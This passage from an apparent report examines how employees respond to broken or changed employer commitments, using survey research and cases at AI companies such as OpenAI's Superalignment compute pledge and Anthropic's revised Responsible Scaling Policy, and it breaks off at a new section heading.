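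Part of the explanation is that "voice" means different things in different surveys. In Rusbult's scheme it means trying to get a problem fixed, including by complaining about the breach itself. Li and colleagues define it as constructive advice that helps the organisation. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological Contract Breach and Destructive Voice*, studied hurtful or disparaging criticism of how the organisation works.

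Lin and colleagues thought that people who experience a breach feel unjustly deprived of something they had earned, and then attack the policies and procedures they hold responsible. They tested this on 168 pairs of employees and supervisors in China, another 293 pairs, and 170 people in the United States who reported on themselves. In all three studies, people who reported more breach felt more deprived, and those who felt more deprived voiced more hostile criticism. They also argue that people who feel deprived offer fewer constructive ideas, because they save those for employers who treat them well, but hostile criticism was the only kind of speaking up in their model.

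| What counts as voice | What Ines might do at Larkfield | What the surveys found |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get the problem put right | Ask executives to restore the three weeks of testing | More of it with breach (Turnley and Feldman, 1999) |
| Constructive suggestions | Propose a faster test for the next model | No reliable relationship with the psychological contract (Li and colleagues) |
| Hostile criticism | Tell colleagues that the safety policy is worthless | More of it with breach (Lin and colleagues) |

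So the results may all be right, since after a breach Ines could complain more, become more scathing, and offer no more suggestions than before. But the surveys also differ in other ways. Li and colleagues measured the strength of the psychological contract, which isn't quite the opposite of breach, and they controlled for the employer's personnel practices, which were themselves related to voice. To settle this, someone would need to measure all three kinds of voice in the same employees.

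Whether a remark is a complaint or hostile criticism is also a matter of opinion. If Ines told a meeting that six days of testing had made a mockery of the policy, she might think she was trying to get the problem fixed, while the executive who had approved the release might call the remark destructive, and both could be right.

None of these surveys of voice measured silence, and how much people speak up doesn't show how much they withhold. A manager who complains more about a lost bonus may still keep quiet about a falsified safety record. Someone who raises three of her ten concerns speaks up more than a colleague who raises one of two, but she also withholds seven concerns while the colleague withholds one.

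### Support, ties and explanations

Several recent studies examine why some people plan to leave after a breach and others don't. In *You betrayed me*, Park, Wolfart and colleagues (2025) found that breach was more strongly related to intention to leave among nurses who felt better supported by their organisation, although one might expect employees who feel valued to be more forgiving. The researchers recruited only 107 nurses online and surveyed each of them once.

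Earlier work suggests the opposite. Lin and colleagues found that breach was less likely to make people feel deprived when supervisors gave emotional support. *Not all responses to breach are the same* (2008), which followed employees over time, found that a good relationship with the boss made people feel less betrayed. Support from the organisation, which is what Park and colleagues measured, also affected how far a breach turned into a feeling of betrayal. The difference between support from a boss and support from the organisation therefore can't fully explain the conflicting results. Part of the explanation may be that feeling betrayed and planning to leave are different reactions, and support need not affect both in the same way. Nurses who felt unsupported may also have already wanted to leave, so a broken promise could add little.

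Many safety staff chose their employer because they believed it took the dangers of AI more seriously than most. If the pattern found among nurses also holds for them, the developers whose own staff think most highly of them would have the most to lose by breaking a commitment.

He, Chen and Shafait surveyed 392 people at knowledge-based businesses in China for *How psychological contract violation impacts turnover intentions of knowledge workers* (2023). They use the word "violation", but their questionnaire covers six areas in which an employer might fall short, so it is closer to a measure of breach. The overall score correlated with intention to leave at 0.41. Of the six areas, pay had the weakest correlation (0.29) and the work itself had the strongest (0.38), though the differences are small. The correlation for resources for doing the work, which for a safety researcher would include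 computing power, was 0.30.

The link between breach and intention to leave was weaker among employees with more ties to colleagues, the organisation and the surrounding community. On five-point scales, an extra point of breach went with about 0.58 points more intention to leave among people with few ties (one standard deviation below the average), and about 0.25 among people with many (one standard deviation above). These figures are a rough calculation from the paper's coefficients, and assume that the researchers measured scores from the average, as is usual. People with many ties stay partly because leaving would disrupt their lives, and the study does not show whether they were any more willing to object.

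An employer can also try to explain an apparent breach. A credible reason should help, since Robinson and Morrison found that the perceived cause of a breach affects how angry people get. *I'm betrayed and I'm gone* (De Clercq and Pereira, 2023) looked at plans to quit, and included how efficiently leaders communicate and how well they keep people informed among the factors that might weaken the effect of a breach. For safety staff, a good explanation could correct a misunderstanding about what the company had promised, or it could persuade them to accept a broken promise that they ought to have challenged. Fewer people might plan to leave in either case, so a fall in that number wouldn't show which had happened.

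Frequent change can weaken the psychological contract even when the employer announces each change openly. Akhtar, Bal and Long (2016), in *Exit, voice, loyalty, and neglect reactions to frequency of change*, surveyed 398 non-managerial employees in financial services in Pakistan. Employees who experienced more frequent change were less likely to feel that their employer had kept its side of the bargain, and this was associated with more exit and voice. A developer that revises its safety policy every few months might therefore see reactions much like those to a broken promise, even if it follows each version exactly.

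### Who answered the questionnaires

Almost all of this research relies on self-reports, and most of it measures people only once. Of the 95 samples that Jayaweera and colleagues pooled, 15 came from studies that followed people over time. Some studies do record who leaves. For example, *Psychological contract breach and voluntary turnover among newcomers* followed up on 243 recruits eight months later. But intention to leave is much easier to measure and remains the usual choice, as in Yang and Yaacob's *Understanding turnover intention among preschool teachers in China* (2026).

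A one-time survey also misses people who have already left. If the five angriest testers resigned from Larkfield in June, a survey in July would cover a calmer team, and the researchers might conclude that the shortened test had upset few people. They could then underestimate the importance of breach, particularly in small teams like those that work on AI safety.

The survey respondents include nurses, hotel staff, bank employees, teachers and volunteers, and few resemble safety researchers at a frontier developer. Even in He and colleagues' survey of 392 knowledge workers, only 12 had doctorates. Safety researchers' good job prospects should make it easier for them to act on a plan to leave, but their unvested equity may be worth far more than anything a nurse would give up by resigning. These differences work in opposite directions, so there is no good reason to assume that the average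 correlation of about 0.10 between breach and leaving applies to safety researchers.

Topa and colleagues report that breach has weaker effects on people who have been with an employer longer. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and much of the staff at every frontier developer joined later than that, so safety teams may react more strongly than the averages suggest.

The promises in these surveys also differ from an AI company's safety commitments. In Turnley and Feldman's 1999 survey, the managers who reported the most breach worked at firms that were restructuring or cutting jobs, and their grievances were mainly about job security, pay and promotion. Zhao and colleagues compared breaches of transactional and relational promises, both of which concern what the employee gets. Neither study covers an employer's promise to protect other people, so Thompson and Bunderson's prediction of principled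 dissent remains largely untested by these surveys.

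## Studies that follow employees after a breach, including those who joined for a cause

A one-time survey can't show whether Ines objected before or after she started looking for another job. To learn the order of events, researchers have to go back to the same people later or reconstruct disputes step by step.

Robinson and Rousseau (1994), in *Violating the Psychological Contract*, surveyed 128 management graduates just after they were recruited and again two years later. By then, 54.8% said their employer had violated their psychological contract. In this early paper, "violated" refers to the broken promise itself, not the anger that may follow. Those who reported a broken promise trusted their employer less, were less satisfied and were more likely to have left. But only the second survey could ask about broken promises, so people who had already resigned were judging a former employer.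 Some may have remembered its failings more clearly because they wanted to justify leaving.

What employees think they are owed also changes over time. In *Changing Obligations and the Psychological Contract*, Robinson, Kraatz and Rousseau (1994) followed business-school alumni through their first two years of work. They came to believe that they owed their employer less and that it owed them more. When the employer had broken its commitments, some of the obligations they felt towards it declined further. A researcher at an AI company could therefore come to see a breach in her second year even if the company has treated her the same way throughout, because she now believes it owes her more.

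Supervisors may not notice when employees put in less effort after a breach. In *Pace or Plummet?* (2025), a study of breach and performance, supervisors rated employees at four points over a year. The researchers found two patterns, and 95.5% of the employees fit the one they called "Steady Achievers". That is consistent with the weak pooled correlation between breach and performance of the job itself, but supervisors can only rate what they see. If Ines stopped volunteering to check colleagues' test designs for mistakes, her rating might stay the same while Larkfield's testing got worse.

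*Unravelling the Role of Time in Psychological Contract Process* points out that even studies that follow the same people over time usually collect data at only a few points. With two surveys two years apart, researchers can't tell whether someone resigned the week after a broken promise or after eighteen months of argument.

### From evidence to ultimatums

Schalk and colleagues examined 31 Dutch cases that show more of what happens in between. Ten managers at the car-leasing company, which had recently gone through several mergers, described 23 disputes with their staff, and court reports supplied the other eight. In every case the employee was upset and had complained to someone higher up.

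The researchers sorted the complaints by the five methods introduced earlier: presenting evidence (a "factual appeal"), proposing a solution, going over the manager's head, threatening to resign, and repeating the complaint. For example, one woman who missed a bonus made a factual appeal when she wrote notes on her own performance to attach to her appraisal. Earlier research found that people see presenting evidence and proposing solutions as competent ways to disagree, but see going over a manager's head and threatening to resign more as challenges to the manager's standing.

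Most of the employees began mildly, 21 by presenting facts and four by proposing a solution. Outcomes differed according to how they began.

| First step | Cases | Relationship repaired or improved | Stayed on worse terms | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual appeal | 21 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Proposed solution | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Going over the manager's head | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Threat to resign | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

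All 12 employees who got a good result had started by presenting facts or a solution. Neither of the two who started by threatening to resign left. Thirteen employees did leave, but that figure overstates how often complaints end in resignation or dismissal. Eight of them came from court cases, all of which ended with the employee gone, and the researchers had found those cases with search terms that included "end of contract". Of the 23 disputes at the leasing company, 12 ended well, six left the employee on worse terms and five ended with the employee leaving.

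Of the 31 employees, 24 complained more than once. Thirteen of these moved from milder to more threatening methods, eight went back and forth, two kept repeating a mild method, and one started with a threat and then softened. Among these 24, escalation was about as common in those who got a good result (five of ten) as in those who left (six of 11). At the leasing company, ten of the 17 employees who complained repeatedly got a good result, compared with two of the six who complained once. Persistence may have helped there, but the numbers are far too small to be sure.

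Most of the employees who left or stayed on worse terms had threatened to resign at some point, while most of those who got a good result never did. A few threats did work. Schalk and colleagues suggest that a manager on good terms with their own boss may be able to do more for an employee, and that companies may give way more readily to strong performers. Safety researchers with rare skills might therefore be more likely to succeed with an ultimatum than most of the leasing company's staff, at least if executives believe they would leave.

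The threats may not have caused the bad outcomes. Some of these disputes could already have been going badly, and Schalk and colleagues had little information about earlier breaches. Zhong, Michel and Wayne (2021), in *When the Past and the Present Collide*, draw on the idea that people judge a new breach by contrast with an earlier one. On that view, staff could react differently to the same shortened test depending on whether it was Larkfield's first lapse or its third.

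The managers' accounts also leave out anyone who never complained, because the researchers selected only cases in which somebody had complained. The study therefore can't show how often people speak up before they leave.

The disputes were also not all about broken promises in the strict sense, since only four of the 31 case descriptions mention a promise. Two of those four concerned a promised permanent contract. One employee got a good result, while the other left after five months of conflict. Most of the other disputes were about matters such as a refused pay rise or a disappointing appraisal. In one case the company had switched to performance-based appraisals, which resembles Larkfield's open change of policy in the second version of Ines's story. That employee escalated over a few months and also got a good result.

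### When speaking up comes before leaving

*Voice more and stay longer*, a paper on ethical leadership, cites earlier research suggesting that people who can air their concerns are less likely to quit. A study of restaurants suggests that this depends on whether the manager can act on those concerns.

McClean, Burris and Detert (2013), in *When Does Voice Lead to Exit?*, collected data from 136 restaurants over two periods. They looked at how open the management team was to change, how far managers took part in decisions, and whether managers could get resources from the wider organisation. Restaurants in which employees spoke up more had lower turnover where each of these was high, and higher turnover where each was low.

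A likely explanation is that employees who speak up learn from how their employer responds. If a cook reports that the fryer keeps overheating and nothing happens, she may conclude that nothing ever will. But the researchers compared whole restaurants, so the people who spoke up were not necessarily the ones who left. The cook might stay and keep complaining while the waiters who heard her looked for jobs at safer restaurants.

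This matters for safety teams because their managers often agree with them but lack the power to act. Ines's manager may want the full three weeks of testing as much as she does. But if he has no say over release dates and can't get more processors, encouraging his team to speak up could make them leave sooner. In the restaurants, speaking up and turnover rose together under similar conditions.

Being heard may matter as much as speaking. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* surveyed 7,578 employees of a restaurant chain and their 335 general managers about how much each employee spoke up. Employees did well when they and their managers agreed that they spoke up a lot. A safety researcher may think she has warned her manager five times about a test, while the manager remembers one vague remark in a meeting. She could then resign believing that the company had ignored her.

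People who have decided to leave may also stop trying to improve things. In *Quitting before leaving*, Burris, Detert and Chiaburu (2008) studied 499 restaurant managers and treated the intention to leave as a form of psychological detachment. Managers who were more inclined to leave spoke up less about possible improvements. Detachment also helped to explain why managers with poor or abusive bosses kept quiet. Emotional commitment to the organisation did not predict whether managers spoke up, which fits poorly with Hirschman's view that attachment makes people more likely to complain before leaving.

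Together, the restaurant findings suggest that an employee raises a problem, gets no result, begins to think about leaving, stops making suggestions and eventually leaves, though no single study has followed the whole sequence. Suppose Ines argues against the shortened test in March, gives up in June and resigns in October. A researcher who looked only at her last three months would conclude that she left without objecting, and would count her case as support for Hirschman's prediction about easy exits. That researcher would miss that she had spoken up first, as Rusbult's theory predicts for people with good alternatives.

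Her silence in the summer could also mislead Larkfield's executives, who might think she had changed her mind. *If You've Got Leaving on Your Mind* proposes that people preparing to leave unknowingly "leak" behaviour that managers and colleagues can observe. If this is right, a persistent critic who suddenly goes quiet deserves some attention.

### What experiments add

All of these studies observe people whose circumstances differ in many ways, so they can't show that a broken promise caused anyone to leave. A badly run company may break promises, pay poorly and exhaust its staff, and any of these could lead people to leave.

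An experiment could separate them. Researchers would make everyone the same promise, break it for a randomly chosen half, and compare what the two halves did. Such experiments are rare in this field, and critics have complained about its dependence on questionnaires. Rusbult's mock newsroom, described earlier, gives stronger evidence of causation than a survey does, but it varied only how well the alternative task paid. The results suggest that a better alternative causes more people to ask for a transfer. They don't show what the worsening treatment caused, because all 80 students received it.

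Laboratory experiments also can't reproduce much of what makes a breach serious. Withholding a small bonus from a student is not like breaking a promise she has spent three years building a career around. Nearly all the evidence on people who joined an organisation to serve a cause comes from hospitals, charities and surveys of graduates.

### People who joined for a cause

Bunderson found that doctors were most likely to be dissatisfied, think about quitting and leave when they thought their employer had neglected its administrative obligations. Perceived neglect of its professional obligations was most closely associated with weaker commitment to the organisation, lower productivity and less satisfied patients. If safety researchers react as these doctors did, a badly run office could lead to more resignations than a skipped safety test, though the skipped test would do more damage to the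 work of those who stay.

That is nearly the opposite of principled dissent. It also seems to conflict with Deng and colleagues' study of 362 medical professionals and 129 of their supervisors. Staff who thought the hospital had failed its cause brooded about it, which led them to reaffirm the values that mattered most to them at work. Those who did then took more initiative in serving patients and worked harder to improve their skills. The pattern was stronger among people who identified closely with their profession.

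Both findings could be true. Deng and colleagues traced one chain of reactions, from brooding to better service. The same breach could also discourage people and make them work less, and the overall effect would depend on which reaction was stronger. Nielsen and colleagues point out that staff in the hospital study who reported more breach also identified less with their profession. A breach may therefore gradually weaken the professional identity that helps people respond by working harder.

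Of the things these studies measured, brooding is also about the closest to burnout. A doctor who keeps thinking at home about how the hospital failed its patients, and then does more for them the next day, may be heading for exhaustion even though her patients are better off for now.

Findings on volunteers are also mixed. Among 215 volunteers at 43 Belgian non-profit organisations, those who thought the organisation had kept fewer of its obligations were more inclined to leave, neglect their tasks and argue aggressively, and less inclined to discuss problems considerately. Anger seemed to account for much of the aggressive arguing, and loss of trust for the neglect. The volunteers answered a single questionnaire, which covered obligations of every kind, including recognition, and they reported how they would probably react to a problem. Other research found that volunteers worked harder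 when an organisation broke promises connected with its values, which is closer to what Deng and colleagues found in the hospital.

Nielsen and colleagues followed a wider range of workers for longer. They recruited 1,491 alumni of an American university who worked full-time and asked whether their employer was preventing them from doing more good for other people through their work. Two weeks later, they asked whether the employer had met its obligations to its stated mission, and two weeks after that, they asked about slacking, such as daydreaming or deliberately working slowly. A year later, they found out what had become of 786 of the participants, of whom 114 (14.5%) had left by choice.

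People who had felt blocked from doing good were somewhat more likely to leave. The correlation was 0.13, similar to the newer pooled estimate for breaches of all kinds. They were also more likely to think the employer had let its mission down, and according to their co-workers, they spoke less favourably about the employer to outsiders.

The broken ideological contract explained very little of why people left, although the researchers had expected it to explain the departures. Once they took the other measures into account, how well the employer had served its mission had almost no direct relationship with whether people left (a coefficient of −0.01, where 0 means no relationship). They did find an indirect link: people who thought the employer had failed its mission slacked more, and people who slacked more were more likely to leave. But by a rough calculation from the paper's figures,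 this link accounted for only about 3% of the overall relationship between feeling blocked and leaving.

However, this is weak evidence about serious breaches. Participants rated how well their employer served the mission on a five-point scale, from much less than it owed them to much more. The average was 3.61, so the typical participant had little to complain about. Only about 2% of the invited alumni took part, and the study didn't measure whether people objected before they slacked off or left.

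People blamed fairly mundane obstacles. Nielsen and colleagues asked about 11 of them, and "certain organizational rules" accounted for about 35% of what all 11 together could explain, while supervisors accounted for about 12%. A safety researcher may likewise become disillusioned after months of waiting for permission to publish, even if no executive has decided to abandon the mission. Nielsen and colleagues add that some employees may idealise what the organisation promised and expect it to ignore its budget. Such employees would feel a breach where an outsider might see only a disagreement about what the mission requires.

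When an employer fails its mission, employees may also doubt its promises beyond the ideological ones. In a separate survey of 115 nurses, those who felt blocked from helping patients thought their employer had fallen short on its mission and were also less satisfied that it had kept its promises of support and security. The researchers found no clear difference in strength between the two relationships. Nurses who think a hospital doesn't care about its patients may conclude that it won't care about its staff either.

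Some professionals turn from the cause to their own interests. *Making do by getting real* (2022) examines psychological contract violation among early-career doctors. It describes career behaviour that was sometimes haphazard or self-serving, and discusses how this self-interest could affect patient care. An AI researcher might similarly stop arguing about safety and move to the team with the best pay or the most interesting problems. The company's turnover figures would not show this, because she would still work there.

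A cause can also make people more patient. Cnop-Nielsen (2020), in *A multi method study of the ideologically infused psychological contract*, studied staff in the children's cancer department of a public hospital. When the hospital met its obligations to the mission, staff found it easier to get past its smaller failings. Safety staff who trust an AI developer's commitment to safety would probably tolerate a late bonus or a cramped office. If they lose that trust, they may become less tolerant, and old grievances about pay could start to matter.

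Thompson and Bunderson's prediction of principled dissent therefore has only partial support. Some people respond to an ideological breach by working harder for the cause, but others withdraw effort or put themselves first. Researchers have paid much less attention to whether people confront the employer, which is the part of the prediction most relevant to whether safety staff will raise the alarm. The Belgian volunteers, who were asked directly about speaking up, became more combative and less constructive when they thought the organisation had let them down. Some of that combativeness may have been principled, but the questionnaire couldn't show whether volunteers were defending the charity's purpose or pursuing personal concerns such as travel expenses.

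### How far doctors and volunteers resemble safety researchers

Doctors, volunteers and safety researchers all do work meant to benefit other people, and many chose it for that reason. Like doctors, safety researchers have specialised training and a professional community outside their employer. But unlike doctors, who meet their patients, they seldom meet anyone a dangerous model might harm. Nielsen and colleagues found that feeling blocked was more closely linked to disappointment with how well the employer served its mission when people had more contact with those they helped. This suggests that distance should soften a safety researcher's reaction. But she may believe that millions of lives are at stake, or that her own family is at risk, and few of the alumni surveyed can have thought that about their jobs.

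Doctors can also do more than safety staff to make up for their employer's failings. A doctor can help a neglected patient that evening by staying late. Ines can't test a model without access to it and enough processors, and even an excellent test does little good if the executives release the model before she finishes. Safety staff may therefore have less opportunity to do the compensating work that Deng and colleagues found in the hospital, which would leave them with a starker choice between objecting, giving up and leaving.

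Volunteers also lose no salary when they quit, while a safety researcher may forfeit a great deal of unvested equity. Leaving is harder still for people who care about a particular kind of work if few other employers offer it. In *Professional work ideology and psychological contracts*, O'Donohue and Nelson (2023) interviewed nurses at a hospital that was the only public provider of many services in its city, and concluded that the nurses' psychological contracts had a strong ideological element. A nurse there who believed in public medicine would have had trouble finding another employer nearby that offered it. Safety researchers can find other jobs more easily, but only a few companies train frontier models, and someone who wants to study such a model before its release usually has to work for one of them.

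The biggest difference may be in what people think of the organisation. A doctor who is furious with her hospital rarely believes that patients would be better off if it closed, but some safety researchers come to believe that the world would be safer if their employer slowed down or stopped. For those researchers, working harder could mean helping the company do what they object to, and the studies of doctors and volunteers are little guide to how people behave in that position.

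## Departures after broken, changed or disputed commitments at AI companies

Since 2024, researchers have resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings often enough that commentators treat such resignations as a genre. The warnings sound alike but arise from different kinds of dispute. Sometimes the company had made a promise that outsiders could compare with its conduct. More often, the researcher thought the company was taking too much risk or making money in the wrong way, but no company promise clearly ruled that out.

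The table applies the test from the Larkfield story to five disputes.

| Dispute | What the company had promised | Who says it broke the promise | The company's answer | Raised inside first? | Did anyone leave? | What they said publicly | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing power, 2023–24 | 20% of what it had "secured to date", over four years | People who spoke to Fortune | It had more to do on safety and would do it | Yes, by Leike | Leike and Sutskever | Leike criticised OpenAI's priorities; Sutskever praised the company | Probably broken |
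| Anthropic's RSP 3.0, February 2026 | To pause if its safeguards fell behind its models | Outside critics | Pausing alone would not help, and the policy was always open to revision | Staff discussed drafts for months | Nobody is known to have left over it | Several staff defended the change; one also admitted that staff had oversold the old policy | Openly changed, with spoken assurances in dispute |
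| Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Nothing he is known to have named | Nobody | He made no specific charge to answer | Unknown | Yes | A letter about a world in peril and a conflict of values | Too vague to classify |
| Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | That advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers | Nobody; Hitzig feared a later breach | It would keep advertisements and answers apart | Unknown | Yes | A newspaper essay | Disputed |
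| Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Nothing he is known to have named | Nobody | It had some of the industry's strongest safeguards | Unknown | Yes | Posts and an interview about a dangerous race | Disputed |

Of the five people who left, only Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma led safety teams. Jacob Coxon trained models, and Zoë Hitzig's complaint was about advertising. There is therefore less evidence about safety staff in the strict sense than readers would expect from the number of headlines.

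### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could keep control of AI systems much more capable than themselves. Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led it with Leike. The announcement invited researchers to apply and included the pledge of computing power. For recruits, the pledge was about the most practical promise OpenAI could have made, because experiments on large models need many processors.

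Both leaders resigned in mid-May 2024, ten months later. Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, The American Bazaar reports. He said his team had struggled to get computing power in the preceding months, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it. Later that month Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and had never given it anything close to the promised fifth.

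The wording was ambiguous. Suppose OpenAI had 1,000 processors in July 2023. A researcher might have expected 200 of them for each of the next four years, or 800 processor-years. An executive might have thought that 200 processor-years over the whole period would be enough, an average of 50 processors at a time. The executive could also have planned to provide most of that near the end, and on that reading OpenAI still has until July 2027.

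But if OpenAI had meant to deliver the computing power later, it could have told the team so. Instead, it closed the team. OpenAI could still say that other groups have used the computing power for the same purpose, and only its own records would settle that. Based on what former staff and reporters have described, OpenAI probably broke its promise, and the refused requests are better explained by reneging than by an honest misunderstanding.

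Leike objected first and left when that failed, which is the order Rusbult's theory predicts for people with good alternatives. He joined Anthropic within weeks to do similar work. Sutskever, who had co-led the team with Leike, left the same week. As a board member he had voted to remove Altman in November 2023, but when he left he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. In this report's terms, Leike's was a public departure and Sutskever's was exit alone.

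Not everyone who later left OpenAI's safety work said they did so over the broken pledge. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over much of that work and then moved to Anthropic in August 2024. He wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support for safety research, and that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in it. He may have been tactful, or his experience may have differed from Leike's.

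### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the hardest of these cases. The company adopted it in September 2023 as a set of if-then rules. It defined a series of safety levels, each with its own safeguards against misuse and theft. If a model became able to give real help with biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic would have to apply the stricter safeguards of a higher level. If it couldn't do that in time, Anthropic wrote in the first version, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

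On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0, which drops the commitment to pause alone. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- The thresholds had turned out to be blurred. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.
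- Governments had moved towards competitiveness and economic growth, and had done less about safety than Anthropic had hoped.
- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic now keeps one list of measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do and another of measures it recommends for the whole industry. It also sets itself public safety goals, which it describes as non-binding. It rejected the alternative of defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply, saying this would go against the spirit of the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company now argues some of the old commitments only make sense if other developers match them, because a cautious company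 that stopped alone might fall behind. Semafor quotes an executive making the same argument, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who had led the work on the new policy, published his own defence of it the same day, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He did not think that current models posed a high risk of catastrophe, and he had known for some time that strong regulation was unlikely. He wanted the change mainly because he thought the old policy was badly designed. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have the required security by then without a pause that might last for years. If Anthropic paused alone on ambiguous evidence, he expected others to see it as a false alarm.

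Karnofsky also thought the pledge was distorting Anthropic's judgement of its own models, because people assessing danger feel pressure to find less of it when a finding could oblige their company to stop work. A critic commenting on his post said this was a reason to doubt that Anthropic could govern itself at all, and complained that the company had relieved the pressure by removing the consequences of finding danger. Karnofsky replied that he meant ordinary psychological pressure, such as reluctance to admit a mistake, not pressure from executives.

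Both may be right about the consequences. Assessors who no longer fear triggering a pause can be franker, as Karnofsky hopes. But their frankness is less useful to the public if the company can read the assessment, agree that the risk is high, and carry on.

### What Anthropic's staff had told people

Critics complain that Anthropic's employees spent years describing the policy as firmer than it was. Few say that the company should have kept the rule whatever the consequences. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, wrote that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Ulysses among the Sirens. He added that they said at events that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not secure its models against state-backed hackers.

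He quoted parts of an exchange in which someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered that the conditions were very clear and that the critic must not have read the policy. After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said that critics were misreading his answer, and that he had been explaining what the policy's conditions were, not saying that Anthropic would never change them.

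Habryka replied with an analogy in which a user asks a website's owner whether the site will pass on his private messages, and the owner points to a privacy policy that rules this out. A week later the owner uses a clause that allows changes to the policy, rewrites it and passes the messages on. The owner had described the policy accurately, but the user wanted to know what would happen to his messages.

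The analogy is good, although the original critic's question can be read either way. Hubinger also seems to have meant what he said. According to Mowshowitz, he had predicted a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would force it to pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. If Hubinger expected the rule to hold, he misled people unintentionally. Morrison and Robinson would call that incongruence, because he and his listeners attached different meanings to "commit".

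Another critic argued that people had made career decisions based on the pledge. Karnofsky answered that he had seen many such claims and guessed they had at least some truth to them. But he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had made important plans because of it; he had mostly seen the Hubinger quotation. He could not recall hearing such promises himself, though he had been at Anthropic for only about a year.

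It is fair to ask the critics for evidence, and they have provided some. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0 of the policy, thought the Hubinger exchange was a poor example. But he wrote that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than the new policy does. He called this poor judgement and included himself among those at fault. He also accepted that talk about the policy had played some role in recruiting safety-minded staff, though he thought an earlier impression that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more. Thomas had nothing to gain by admitting this, so his account is better evidence than the recollections of long-standing critics.

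Nobody has yet supplied the other half of what Karnofsky asked for, and the critics who have come forward are mostly outsiders. Testimony from a named employee who took a job because of the pause pledge, and who can say who described it as binding and when, would be much stronger evidence of a broken psychological contract. Such employees may well exist and have reasons to keep quiet. Habryka doubted that the senior staff he had spoken to would claim to have been deceived, because they had drafted the policy and probably helped decide on the change.

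Karnofsky has personal interests in the matter. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and one commenter was astonished that so few people had mentioned the money he and the company's chief executive stood to make. But Habryka himself describes Karnofsky's statements on the policy as consistent over the years. In 2023, Karnofsky worked on the idea of such policies with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and METR's proposal already suggested an exception for cases where less careful rivals rushed ahead.

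### Changed openly or broken?

The old policy, considered only as a written document, resembles the second version of the Larkfield story. Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend it. The company published the amendment, gave reasons, and said it was acting before its models reached the higher levels. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke its promises but credits it for announcing the change instead of quietly ignoring the rule later.

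Version 2 of Anthropic's policy said the company might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous threshold first, or was about to, without equivalent protection, so that Anthropic's own models added little to the risk. Anthropic would then acknowledge how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and press the American government to act. Under version 3.0, as Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic may cross such a threshold before anyone else does. The company made this change through its general power to rewrite the policy rather than through the narrow exception, which a reader could reasonably have taken as the limit of what Anthropic would allow itself. Mowshowitz adds that the first version had set a higher bar for changing the commitments than Anthropic eventually applied.

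Spoken assurances should be judged separately. Suppose a Larkfield manager told Ines at her interview, "Other companies would drop the three weeks of testing under pressure, but we've tied our hands." Larkfield then drops the testing under pressure, openly and by the correct procedure. The written policy allowed the change, but the manager had promised her that Larkfield would not give in to pressure. If Anthropic's employees spoke as Habryka and Thomas describe, some of the people they spoke to have a similar complaint, though it is less clear whether the employees had the authority to promise this for the company.

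This is therefore best classified as an open change of policy that also broke assurances some employees had given. How serious it was to break those assurances depends on who relied on them, and the evidence is weakest on that point.

The timing gives people who joined while the change was under discussion a stronger grievance than existing staff, who had many months to object. Thomas recalled that discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely accessible to staff as early as January 2025. By his account, even more of the staff could see near-final drafts for at least three months before its release. The published policy still contained the pledge all that time. A researcher who joined in the summer of 2025 because of the pledge could not have known when she accepted the job that her new colleagues were already discussing its replacement.

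More than a year of internal discussion may help explain why no one is known to have resigned publicly over version 3.0. Robinson and Morrison found that unfair treatment makes a breach feel worse, and a long discussion is much fairer than a surprise. Many employees also agreed with the change. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, defended it as a search for commitments that would do the most good in a less promising political climate than the company had expected. Thomas thought the new policy was better than the old one, but wrote of feeling "something like mourning or grief" for the spirit of the original.

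Disappointed staff also had few better places to go. In 2024 an unhappy safety researcher at OpenAI could move to Anthropic, as Leike did. A METR staff member who commented on Karnofsky's post listed from memory 21 people at Anthropic who had spent years on safety work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and expected to be wrong about a couple. By 2026, moving to Anthropic no longer meant joining a company with a firm promise to pause. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action on AI risk, commissioned a review whose panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. In Rusbult's terms, the quality of the alternatives had fallen. Ines has less reason to leave Larkfield over its testing rule if every other developer has abandoned a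 similar one.

### Resignations about values, advertising and risk

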